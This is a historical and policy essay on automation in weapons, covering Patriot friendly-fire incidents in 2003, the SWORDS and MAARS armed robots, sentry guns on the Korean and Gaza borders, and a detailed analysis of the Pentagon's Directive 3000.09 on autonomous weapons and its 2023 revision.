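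Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls. The Tornado shootdown fits this description. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer.

Hawley has a stake in this account, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, to no effect. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily.

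Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon and the Army fixed the requirements early but did not test whether operators could cope until near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had little time and information for overruling the computer. This seems right for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had no good second source of information. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because another American aircraft had already identified the jet as friendly, and the Patriot operator had track data to check.

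### Changes since 2003

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask permission. The restriction did no harm in Iraq, because no more missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

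The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which, when on, requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby arrangement without the hidden danger. Training now includes cases like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question the computer's classifications.

Hawley did not think this was enough. The Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. His team had demonstrated a more demanding course with soldiers from a Patriot unit and got good results, but the Army bought some of the training equipment without restructuring the training. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

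The evidence on later cases is limited. Ukraine lost an F-16 in August 2024 during a large Russian air attack, and a Ukrainian member of parliament blamed a Patriot. That was an allegation, not an investigator's finding, so it is weak evidence about the system. Janes reported that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15Es on 2 March 2026 during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected. Kuwait owns Patriots, but that alone doesn't show that one was responsible.

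### Human error without automation

Defenders of automation reply that people also shoot at their own side. CNA found that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 war, and most of the cases it describes involved no automatic weapon. On 28 March, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw something orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a recognition panel. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly forces were nearby. They decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. The F-16 pilot who hit the Patriot radar also made the decision to fire himself.

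Air defence crews make such mistakes even when they have hours of warning that friendly aircraft are nearby. Before the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, the data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators cited the crew's false belief that the link and IFF were working, and the crew's displays labelled two returning jets "unknown". The Defense Science Board had described much the same weaknesses nineteen years earlier.

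The reply is right that requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, and that better IFF might have, but it doesn't show that automatic operation was safe over Iraq. CNA rightly proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. The 2003 losses can't settle that question, because they would have to be compared with the record of manually operated batteries in equally crowded skies, and because people and software made the Patriot errors together.

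## Armed ground robots in Iraq and sentry guns on borders, 2004–2012

The US Army's first armed ground robots left far more to people than Patriot did. They had no software for choosing targets, and their guns fired only when a soldier a few hundred metres away pressed a button. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007 but kept them behind sandbags. In the same period, South Korea and Israel put remotely operated guns on their borders. At least the Korean guns had software that helped search for and track targets.

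### From bomb disposal to SWORDS

American troops in Iraq were used to robots, but not to armed ones. In its *NDIA Briefing* (2007), the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office counted 22 military ground robots deployed in war in 2003 and more than 5,000 in 2007. Troops used them mainly against roadside bombs. In 2006, crews in Iraq sent robots on 30,000 missions, found and cleared 11,100 bombs, and lost 150 robots.

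In the defence authorization act for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. RS JPO's *UGS Roadmap Addendum* still cited that goal in 2012. Thousands of bomb-disposal robots did little to bring it closer, because they weren't combat vehicles.

One of those robots was the TALON, a tracked machine made by Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company that the British defence firm QinetiQ bought in 2004. Bob Quinn, who ran the TALON business, told the Los Angeles Times that soldiers who liked the robot had asked for an armed version (*Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*). According to StrategyPage's *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007), the manufacturers spent their own money on armed versions and lobbied a reluctant Pentagon for years to let them test the robots in battle.

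Foster-Miller and engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons laboratory in New Jersey, put a remote-controlled gun mount on a TALON robot. The work took six months and cost about $2 million. They called the result SWORDS. Dean and Zecca (2006), who managed the project for the company and the Army, give the full name as "Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System". Each robot cost $200,000. It stood about a metre tall, weighed roughly 200 pounds, drove at up to 5 miles an hour and ran for two to four hours on its batteries.

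The engineers tried SWORDS with rifles, grenade launchers and rockets, but for the first robots sent to war they chose the M249, a light machine gun that infantry squads already carried. The Los Angeles Times reported that the robot could hold about 350 rounds for it. The Army planned to start with only 200, according to Magnuson's National Defense magazine report, *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*. At the gun's rate of 750 rounds a minute, 200 rounds would last 16 seconds of continuous fire.

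### What the gunner saw and controlled

The gunner worked from a 30-pound control unit with two joysticks, a handful of buttons and a screen showing pictures from the robot's four cameras. The robot contributed very little else to targeting. The gunner did everything from finding a target on the screen to checking what the bullets had hit.

Promoting SWORDS, Quinn claimed that a soldier who could normally hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with it, because the mount was steady and nobody had to squeeze a trigger. In Army tests, gunners had trouble finding and tracking targets until they had more training. They also could not measure the distance to a target, which limited their accuracy, and the engineers wanted to add a laser rangefinder later.

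The radio link was a more serious weakness. Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007) reports that the robots sometimes spun out of control. *Robot Soldiers*, another blog post from that summer, adds that a weak signal could delay an order by up to eight seconds. A robot at full speed would travel about 17 metres in that time, so an order to stop could arrive too late.

The Army asked for several changes before it would let soldiers use the robot:

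- The robot ignored any command that did not arrive promptly, and the control unit warned the gunner when the link was poor.
- The gunner had to complete a three-part arming sequence, with physical and electronic safeties, before firing.
- The gun could not fire while the robot was moving, because the mount had no stabilizer.
- A kill switch shut the whole machine down, and worked at longer range than the ordinary controls.

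"So now we can kill the unit if it goes crazy," Michael Zecca, the Army's project officer, said in an interview reproduced in *Robot Soldiers* (2007).

These changes dealt with late or accidental commands, but they could not improve the gunner's view. The Army had asked for a range of 1,000 metres, but the first version reached only 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight between robot and operator, and 100 to 200 metres without one. Radio interference also made the video cut out in some tests. The planners wanted soldiers to send SWORDS into buildings and down alleys, where walls would block the signal, so the operator would often have had to follow close behind.

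Approval took much longer than announced. An urgent request from commanders in 2004 allowed the Army to shorten its usual testing, and in January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 robots to Iraq that spring. A year later, a soldier showing a SWORDS at the Washington Auto Show said it would probably go "sometime this year" (Gilmore 2006, *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*). By May 2006, two test robots had run for 584 and 527 hours, well over the required 300, and SWORDS received its safety certification that year. After testing that Zecca admitted "has been a struggle", the first three robots reached Iraq in the summer of 2007.

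### Three robots behind sandbags

The Army gave the three robots to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, according to StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007). Dean and Zecca had described how a SWORDS might guard the front of a base and make a short patrol every few hours, scout ahead of foot soldiers, or enter a house first during a search.

The robot did none of the parts of those jobs that required it to move. Quinn told Magnuson for *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with sending the robots on combat missions and had them placed in fixed positions. "Why not just put it on a tripod?" he asked. Magnuson later wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the battlefield commander had already given the order by the time the robots arrived, and that soldiers weighed the chassis down with sandbags.

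Quinn called the Army's position a "chicken or the egg" problem because nobody had worked out tactics for armed ground robots, and nobody could without enough robots to train with. Three machines were hardly enough to equip one unit, let alone leave others for training at home.

The reports from Iraq are thin and not entirely consistent. In October 2007, StrategyPage reported that the brigade's commander wanted twenty more robots, which suggests that somebody saw a use for them. But it also said that no reports had been released on how the first three had performed, so its impression that the tests were going well is weak evidence. The following spring, Popular Mechanics said that SWORDS had never fired at a hostile target, and none of the Army or company statements from that time contradicts it. Because the guns stayed in one place behind the sandbags, soldiers could have fired them at an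 enemy only if one had come into view.

### The "robot rebellion"

In April 2008, an audience member at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh asked Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, what had happened to SWORDS. Fahey replied that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", but said the robots had never fired when they weren't supposed to. Popular Mechanics' *Non-Answer on Armed Robot Pullout from Iraq Reveals Fragile Bot Industry* combined his answer with the claim that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately, and inferred that a SWORDS had "swung around in the wrong direction".

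Other outlets added human targets to the story. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* described, with heavy irony, a robot trying to aim its machine gun at American soldiers. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* made much the same joke. In his published quotations, Fahey never mentioned a gun pointing at friendly troops.

The corrections came within days. Fahey told Wired's defence blog, Danger Room, that SWORDS was "still deployed" (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded*, 2008). Cynthia Black, a Foster-Miller spokeswoman, called the story "an urban legend". She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the 2006 safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and the company responded with duplicate wiring and double soldering. In the third, testers left a robot on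 a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat and shut down, and the robot slid backwards.

Popular Mechanics also backed down, in a statement that the blog opswarfare reproduced in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* (2008). The magazine acknowledged that Fahey had given no date, so the movement might have happened before or after the robots went to Iraq. It had also quoted his warning that after "something that's really bad" it can take 10 or 20 years to try again. Readers thought he was describing an actual accident, but he was explaining why the Army wanted to avoid one.

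That disposes of the rebellion, but the accounts still disagree about what moved and when.

| Account | What moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| Popular Mechanics, quoting Fahey | The gun | No date given |
| Magnuson in 2008, reporting the same talk | The turret | No date given |
| Black, for Foster-Miller | The whole robot in one case; unspecified in the other two | Before the 2006 certification |
| Magnuson, almost a decade after the deployment | The chassis | At a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before deployment |

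According to Dean and Zecca, the robot's mount could turn the gun only 30 degrees to either side. AFCEA's *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight* gives the limit as 20 degrees. A faulty mount therefore could not have pointed the gun at soldiers behind the robot unless the whole machine also turned, which TALON's tracks allowed it to do. Even a small movement of the gun would have been dangerous to anybody standing in front if the gun had also fired.

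The timing matters more than the part that moved. In Black's account, the company found and repaired the faults long before the robots left for Iraq, while in Magnuson's later account, officers saw a certified robot move by itself just before they were supposed to trust it in combat. Magnuson's column gives this as "the story" without naming a witness, and Foster-Miller had an obvious interest in the other version. Both accounts could be partly true if the demonstration took place earlier than Magnuson remembered. There is no good evidence that a SWORDS moved by itself in Iraq, and nobody has identified a soldier there who had one point its gun at him.

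The corrections left the misleading impression that the Army was happy with the robots, and Fahey's e-mail to Danger Room even promised to "expand the use of armed robots". Magnuson, who had listened to the same talk as the Popular Mechanics reporter, heard Fahey say that technical concerns had halted the use of SWORDS, and that after the uncommanded movement "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey blamed the urgent request, which had left no time for thorough engineering. So the Army had kept the robots in Iraq but did not trust them enough to let them drive.

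### Eighty more robots, and MAARS

The Army had approved 80 more SWORDS but never built them. Its spokesman blamed "limited funding in fiscal years 2006-2007", as Ward (2007) reported in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*. SWORDS was not a program of record, so it had no regular place in the Army's budget and its funding had to be found separately each time. By the spring of 2008, the Army's acquisition office had still not requested the money.

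At the price of the first three, 80 robots would have cost $16 million, a small sum for an army fighting two wars. Zecca was probably closer to the real reason when he said "It's not a priority for the Army, yet." He expected that to change once the robots got into firefights, but the order to keep them stationary made firefights unlikely. According to an essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, Foster-Miller later said the military had never planned to buy more than three, but the Army's statements from 2007 contradict this.

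Critics also doubted that SWORDS would survive on a street. *Gun-toting robots*, an item in National Defense, lists some of their objections: a child with a baseball bat could disable the robot, somebody could throw a blanket over it, and insurgents could load it on a truck and drive away with a machine gun. These problems are unrelated to autonomy. A soldier standing next to the robot could prevent them, but the robot was meant to remove the need for a soldier there.

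Foster-Miller responded by building a new machine, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System, or MAARS. QinetiQ North America (2008) announced in June that it had shipped the first one to the US military. The engineers had designed MAARS from the start to carry weapons. SWORDS was top-heavy and could tip over on rough ground, so they made MAARS wider, longer and lower. It weighed 350 pounds with its ammunition, and carried four grenade launchers and a heavier machine gun with 450 rounds.

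MAARS also gave the operator more options short of killing. The operator could speak to people through a loudspeaker, dazzle them with a laser, or fire pepper spray and bean bags. The gun could be pointed at the ground when civilians were nearby. Unlike the gun on SWORDS, it sat in a turret that could turn full circle, so a fault could have pointed it at friendly troops. The new control unit showed the operator where the gun was pointing in relation to friendly forces. Soldiers could drive MAARS by voice but had to enter firing commands by hand.

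Soldiers tried MAARS in an exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, in late 2008. The robots were quiet and hard to see, and their operators drove them close enough to the opposing side to listen to conversations. The opposing side sent teams to hunt the robots, and Charles Dean, the company's program manager, said the MAARS operators "killed" every team. This is the manufacturer's account. The exercise used no live ammunition, and the opponents had no thermal cameras.

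Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who followed the trials for the Army, liked the robot but thought the tests had not been rigorous. He worried about its effect on a nine-person infantry squad. The soldier who controls the robot cannot use a rifle at the same time, and others may have to give the robot covering fire. If it breaks down, they have to recover its machine gun, so a robot meant to protect soldiers might put more of them in danger. England wanted to compare how well a unit did a mission with and without MAARS, but had neither the money nor a unit available. MAARS never became a program of record, and almost a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the American inventory.

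### Sentry guns in Korea and around Gaza

A gun fixed on a border avoids many of these problems. It can't slide down a hill, it can draw power from a cable, and soldiers know in advance what ground it will cover.

South Korea wanted such guns for the Demilitarized Zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip separating it from North Korea. In 2006 Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's arms maker, presented the SGR-A1, which Firlej and Taeihagh call the SGR-1. It had a daylight camera, an infrared camera, a laser rangefinder, and software that detected and tracked people. The maker gave its range as about four kilometres by day and two by night. It also had a loudspeaker and a microphone for challenging intruders and asking for a password. The South Korean army tested sentry guns of this type at a guard post in the zone in 2010.

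As South Korea described the system, the software raises an alarm and a soldier in a command post looks at the pictures. The soldier can talk to the person detected through a loudspeaker before deciding whether to fire. The machine does most of the finding and tracking, but a human is in the loop for the decision to attack.

Accounts differed on whether the gun could fire without that soldier. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2007 that the SGR-A1 had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a human decision, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should decide. In 2010 a company spokesman told the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could not fire automatically at what they detected.

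Both statements could be true, since Samsung may have removed or locked the automatic mode before the trial. Once a machine can track a person and aim an electrically fired gun, letting it shoot by itself mostly requires software. The report is decent evidence that the designers had built an automatic mode by 2007. The denial is weaker evidence that soldiers could not switch it on in 2010, because it came from the manufacturer and no outsider has published an inspection of the guns. No SGR-A1 has been confirmed to have fired at anybody by itself.

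An automatic mode seems easier to defend in the Demilitarized Zone than almost anywhere else, because civilians may not enter most of it, but the software would still have to distinguish attackers from people who cross to surrender. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier got through the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. He would have looked like an infiltrator on camera, and the South Koreans had to talk to him to find out that he wanted to surrender.

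Israel's Sentry Tech guns, made by state-owned Rafael, leave more of the work to people. From about 2008, the Israeli army installed them in armoured housings on small towers along the fence around Gaza. Unlike SWORDS, these guns have killed people. When cameras and other sensors detect movement near the fence, a soldier in a control room, often a young woman doing her military service, points the gun's camera at the spot and studies the picture. If a commander gives permission, she opens the housing and fires by remote control.

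Israeli officers had considered giving the guns more autonomy. In 2007 one of them told Defense News that a person would have to stay in the loop at least in the first phases, which implies that the army saw human control as temporary. Having a soldier in the control room also does not guarantee that a shooting is lawful. The soldier has to judge from a video image whether someone walking towards the fence is carrying a bomb or looking for scrap metal, much as the SWORDS gunner would have had to.

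### What kept people in charge

Engineers kept a human in the loop on SWORDS because the robot could do nothing without one. Formal doctrine on autonomous weapons had little to do with this. The Pentagon had no directive on the subject until November 2012, and Quinn complained that the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots. Jim Lowrie, whose company was developing military robots, told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that a person would decide who was friend or foe "for the foreseeable future", because that was hard for machines to determine.

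Commanders' caution determined whether a robot under full human control could move around with a loaded gun. SWORDS's faults gave them reason to be careful, but it had passed its safety tests and the known faults had fixes, so unreliability alone probably doesn't explain why the robots were kept behind sandbags. Popular Mechanics pointed out that 30 people had died in test flights of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, and it still entered service. But the Osprey had a large programme behind it and could do something no other aircraft could. Commanders in Iraq already had soldiers with machine guns, and gained little by taking a risk on three robots.

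Caution did limit the autonomy of the sentry guns. At least the Korean one seems to have been capable of more than its users allowed. Caution was easier because there was time to consult a person. The SGR-A1 could detect people two kilometres away at night, a distance that takes 24 minutes to walk at 5 km an hour and about eight minutes to run, whereas a Phalanx crew has six seconds. South Korea also had good reason to fear a mistake, since a burst of fire across the truce line might start a battle.

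A person can use that time only if the connection holds, and it is easier to maintain a connection with a gun on a tower than with a robot in a city. American convoys in Iraq carried jammers to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, and the jammers could also interfere with the Army's own robots. Strange Horizons predicted in 2008 that armies would turn to machines that needed less radio control because reliable control was difficult.

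## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, 2012 and 2023

When Army leaders kept SWORDS behind sandbags in 2007, no regulation set how much an armed robot could do by itself. The Department of Defense issued its first such rule, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version on 25 January 2023. The directive sets standards for designing and testing weapons with autonomous functions, and requires senior officials to approve some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though news reports have often treated it as a ban.

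In 2009, an Air Force plan for the next four decades of drones predicted more autonomy, with people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for some decisions. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems predicted that people would keep choosing individual targets for the foreseeable future. Neither document specified who could approve a weapon that chose its own targets.

Officials also worried about accidents. The 2012 directive aimed to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, an aim the Federation of American Scientists highlighted in its report that year. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The directive lists possible causes of failure, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, software errors, lost communications,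 jamming and decoys. It names no past cases, but several of these problems had already occurred on the Vincennes, in Patriot batteries and with SWORDS.

### What the directive covers

The directive is internal policy, not law. A deputy secretary of defense signed each version, and a later deputy secretary can change it. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA (Human Rights Watch, 2023), which has flown armed drones.

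The directive covers the department's weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design to use in battle, whether they kill people or only jam a radar. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded bombs. Since 2023 it has also excluded any autonomous system that is not a "weapon system", as the department's dictionary defines that term. This could leave out software that recommends targets to officers but fires nothing. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

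Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Even a robot that hunts people by itself is not forbidden, but it fits none of the exemptions, so it would need the senior officials' approval.

The rule defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets alone, but whose users always mean to pick the target, seems to fit both definitions. The 2023 text settles many of these cases by treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous for approval, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. People could still argue about a capability that the software has but nobody officially intends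 to use.

### Standards for every weapon

Some requirements apply to all weapons the directive covers, including those that senior officials don't review. The best known is that the weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A more concrete requirement is that the weapon complete its engagements within a period and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

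For example, suppose a commander tells a drone to attack tanks inside a square five kilometres wide. Jamming cuts off satellite navigation, so the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, with an error of up to 2% of the distance flown. After 50 km, it could be a kilometre from where its computer places it. To be sure of staying inside the square, it may attack only when its computer places it at least a kilometre inside every edge. That leaves a square three kilometres wide, or 36% of the original area. If the error grows to 2.5 km, no safe area is left and the drone has to stop attacking. It can request instructions from the operator instead only if the jamming has not blocked its radio.

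Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and test them again after changes. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Better controls might have helped the Patriot officer whose order to ready the launchers caused them to fire in April 2003. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

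The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". It gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Every American weapon goes through testing and management reviews. According to DoD ManTech, the website of a Pentagon manufacturing programme, the directive adds a review by senior officials for autonomous weapons that don't qualify for an exemption. This senior review has two stages.

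Before formal development, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They review the design and plans to check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, that it will stay within limits of time and area, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

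Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief as one of the three reviewing officials. They now check results instead of plans, including tests under realistic conditions, training, and a final legal review. Engineers must have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its use or surroundings that could make it fail.

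Formal development starts fairly late, after a programme has matured its technology and completed a preliminary design, so researchers can build and test an experimental weapon without any of these signatures. But fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, so sending three experimental autonomous robots to a war would require approval.

An approved weapon needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially" from what the officials considered. A software update could be enough to require this, but the directive sets no threshold for a substantial change. The 2023 text also created a working group that the armed services can ask whether a weapon needs senior review.

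The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks that leave little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers. They may select only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
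4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a radar.

Programmes must record why a weapon qualifies, both before formal development and before fielding.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is wider than the one for defending people because it does not limit the weapon to local defence or to countering sudden or overwhelming attacks. The directive also does not require the targeted materiel to be unoccupied. A speedboat with four people aboard is equipment, so a gun that selects speedboats might qualify even though it would kill the crew. Officials could interpret the exemption more narrowly, but its wording does not require them to.

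Even if a weapon fits no exemption, any one of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review afterwards. The general standards for design and testing still apply, and so does a separate requirement for a legal review.

### Four weapons through the flow chart

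A flow chart in the directive turns the exemptions into a series of yes-or-no questions. A yes to any of them sends the weapon into the ordinary approval process. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to senior review. (The opening question also lets through any weapon that a previous senior approval already covers.)

| Proposed weapon | Exemption that applies | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a crewed warship | Supervised defence of people | No |
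| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone sent to attack any tank of one model in an area | None | Yes, at both stages |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat | Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | No |

The Phalanx gun entered service long before the directive. If the Navy proposed it today, it would count as an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets by itself in automatic mode. It would be exempt from the directive's senior review because a sailor supervises it and it protects a crewed ship from missiles that arrive within seconds.

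An operator-supervised weapon must let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so a sailor who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and react will stop the gun after 150 rounds. Phalanx clearly qualifies as operator-supervised only if supervision includes decisions the crew made beforehand, such as when to switch on the automatic mode.

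**The homing missile** is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected an individual ship, so it exits the chart at the first question. If the seeker locks on only after launch, its classification also depends on how the crew fires the missile.

Suppose the missile flies for 200 seconds before its seeker starts searching, and the ship can move at 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second. The ship could be anywhere within 3.1 km of its last known position, a circle of about 30 square kilometres. If other vessels are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is:

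1 − e^(−vessels per km² × area)

With one vessel per 100 square kilometres, the chance is 26%. If an aircraft sends the missile a new position 20 seconds before the seeker switches on, the circle shrinks to about 0.3 square kilometres and the chance falls to 0.3%. Both shots use the same missile against the same ship, but only the crew with the aircraft has done much to ensure the missile hits the ship they chose. The directive doesn't set a minimum probability that the seeker will find only the chosen ship.

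A tank-hunting drone is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if its operator has selected a "specific target group". An order to attack any T-72 in the area doesn't select such a group, because it specifies only a model of tank, so a drone given that order is autonomous. It needs senior review because it isn't defending anything and its force is lethal.

Now suppose the commander orders the same drone to attack the ten T-72s that a scout has just photographed at a crossroads. Those tanks are "a particular formation", which does count, and a drone that can accept only orders of this kind does not need senior review. The software that recognises a T-72 might be identical in both cases, but in this one a person has seen evidence of these ten tanks and decided to attack them.

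The distinction gets weaker as the evidence gets older or the group gets larger. The definition sets no limit on the number of targets, the distance between them or the time since anyone last saw them. Just Security has urged the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a group must be, using the example of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. A programme manager who wants to avoid senior review also has a reason to describe targets as a group whenever the wording allows it.

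The drone needs senior review if its makers build in an "any tank" mode for use in war, even if commanders expect to use it only against chosen formations. If it lacks that mode, commanders need approval to modify it or use it to attack any tank.

**The gun on the uncrewed boat** might do exactly what Phalanx does, but it fails the question about defending people because nobody is on board. It passes the next question, which the Pentagon added in 2023. The gun's supervisor depends on a radio link and may be many kilometres away, whereas the Phalanx supervisor is on the ship.

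### What changed in 2023

The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the update to changes in the department and the world, and to a routine requirement to reissue directives after a certain time. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and Lawfare agreed that the substance had changed little, but found the new text clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny. That description fits the update as a whole, but some of the individual changes matter a great deal.

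| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Under secretary for policy and vice chairman at both stages, joined by the research chief at the first and the acquisition chief at the second |
| Specific target group | Not defined | Defined; a model of tank does not count |
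| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, with a rule on lost communications for uncrewed platforms | Exempt only if they have no autonomous mode; no rule on lost communications |
| Supervised defence of people | Exempt for crewed sites and for weapons on board crewed platforms; may not select humans | Also exempt when the weapon is elsewhere on a network; may select only materiel |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
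| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the standards | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Risk to non-targets | No separate check | A check before formal development |
| Artificial intelligence | No specific rules | Must follow the department's AI ethics principles |
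| Waiver | Policy, acquisition and Joint Chiefs heads may request it; cannot remove the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it; no stated exception for the legal review |

The 2023 definition of a specific target group is probably the most important tightening. Under the 2012 text, an official could have argued that all the T-72 tanks in a certain valley were a specific target group, and that a drone hunting them was therefore semi-autonomous. The new definition makes that argument very hard to sustain. The added limit on area also matters for a drone that searches as it flies, because a time limit alone would allow it to fly a long way.

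The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles loosened the rule by removing a whole category of weapon from senior review. A navy has a sensible reason to protect its uncrewed boats, since losing one may expose crewed ships nearby. But the case for letting Phalanx fire automatically rests on saving sailors' lives, and these boats have no sailors aboard. If a boat's gun hits a fishing boat by mistake, the Navy has risked lives to protect equipment. The Pentagon could have kept the senior review for these guns and approved each type once.

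A smaller edit changed "human operator" in the 2012 definitions to "operator" in 2023. This doesn't allow software to take the operator's place, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The change in how the waiver treats legal reviews also has less effect than the table suggests. The 2012 text explicitly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 text drops that exception, but its waiver covers only the rules on senior review, and another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon.

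### After the radio link fails

The 2012 directive had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could continue towards a target that an authorized person had already selected, but it must not autonomously select and attack others. The 2023 text omits this rule and has no equally specific replacement.

The omission changes little for a drone *designed* to start searching for targets when its link fails. Such a drone needed senior review under the 2012 text because it fell outside the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and it needs review under the 2023 text because it has an autonomous mode. Both texts treat terminal guidance towards a vehicle the operator has chosen as semi-autonomous.

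The omission matters more for accidents. Suppose a drone loses its link, then loses sight of the truck its pilot marked and locks on to a similar truck nearby. The 2012 rule explicitly required engineers to design against this. Since 2023 they have had to rely on general duties to minimize failures, including those caused by poor communications, and to make the weapon stop or ask an operator when it can't complete an attack as intended. A careful engineer would reach the same design under either rule, but the mistake would have been harder for a careless engineer to explain under the old one.

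The gun on the uncrewed boat is a harder case. The old rule would not have covered it, because the gun is autonomous, but in 2012 it would have gone to senior review, where somebody could have asked what happens when the link fails. It is now exempt from that review if it counts as operator-supervised. By definition, the supervisor of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement even when the system fails, and the directive lists "communications degradation" as a cause of failure. Read strictly, this means the gun must stop firing when it loses its link, but the directive does not settle the question. The Navy has a strong reason to prefer a looser reading, because under the strict one an enemy could disarm the boat with a jammer just before attacking it.

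### What counts as appropriate

Critics have objected since 2012 that the directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". One official could use the phrase to approve a drone that searches a desert for ten minutes, and another could use it to approve one that searches a province for ten hours. At UN talks in March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control or judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

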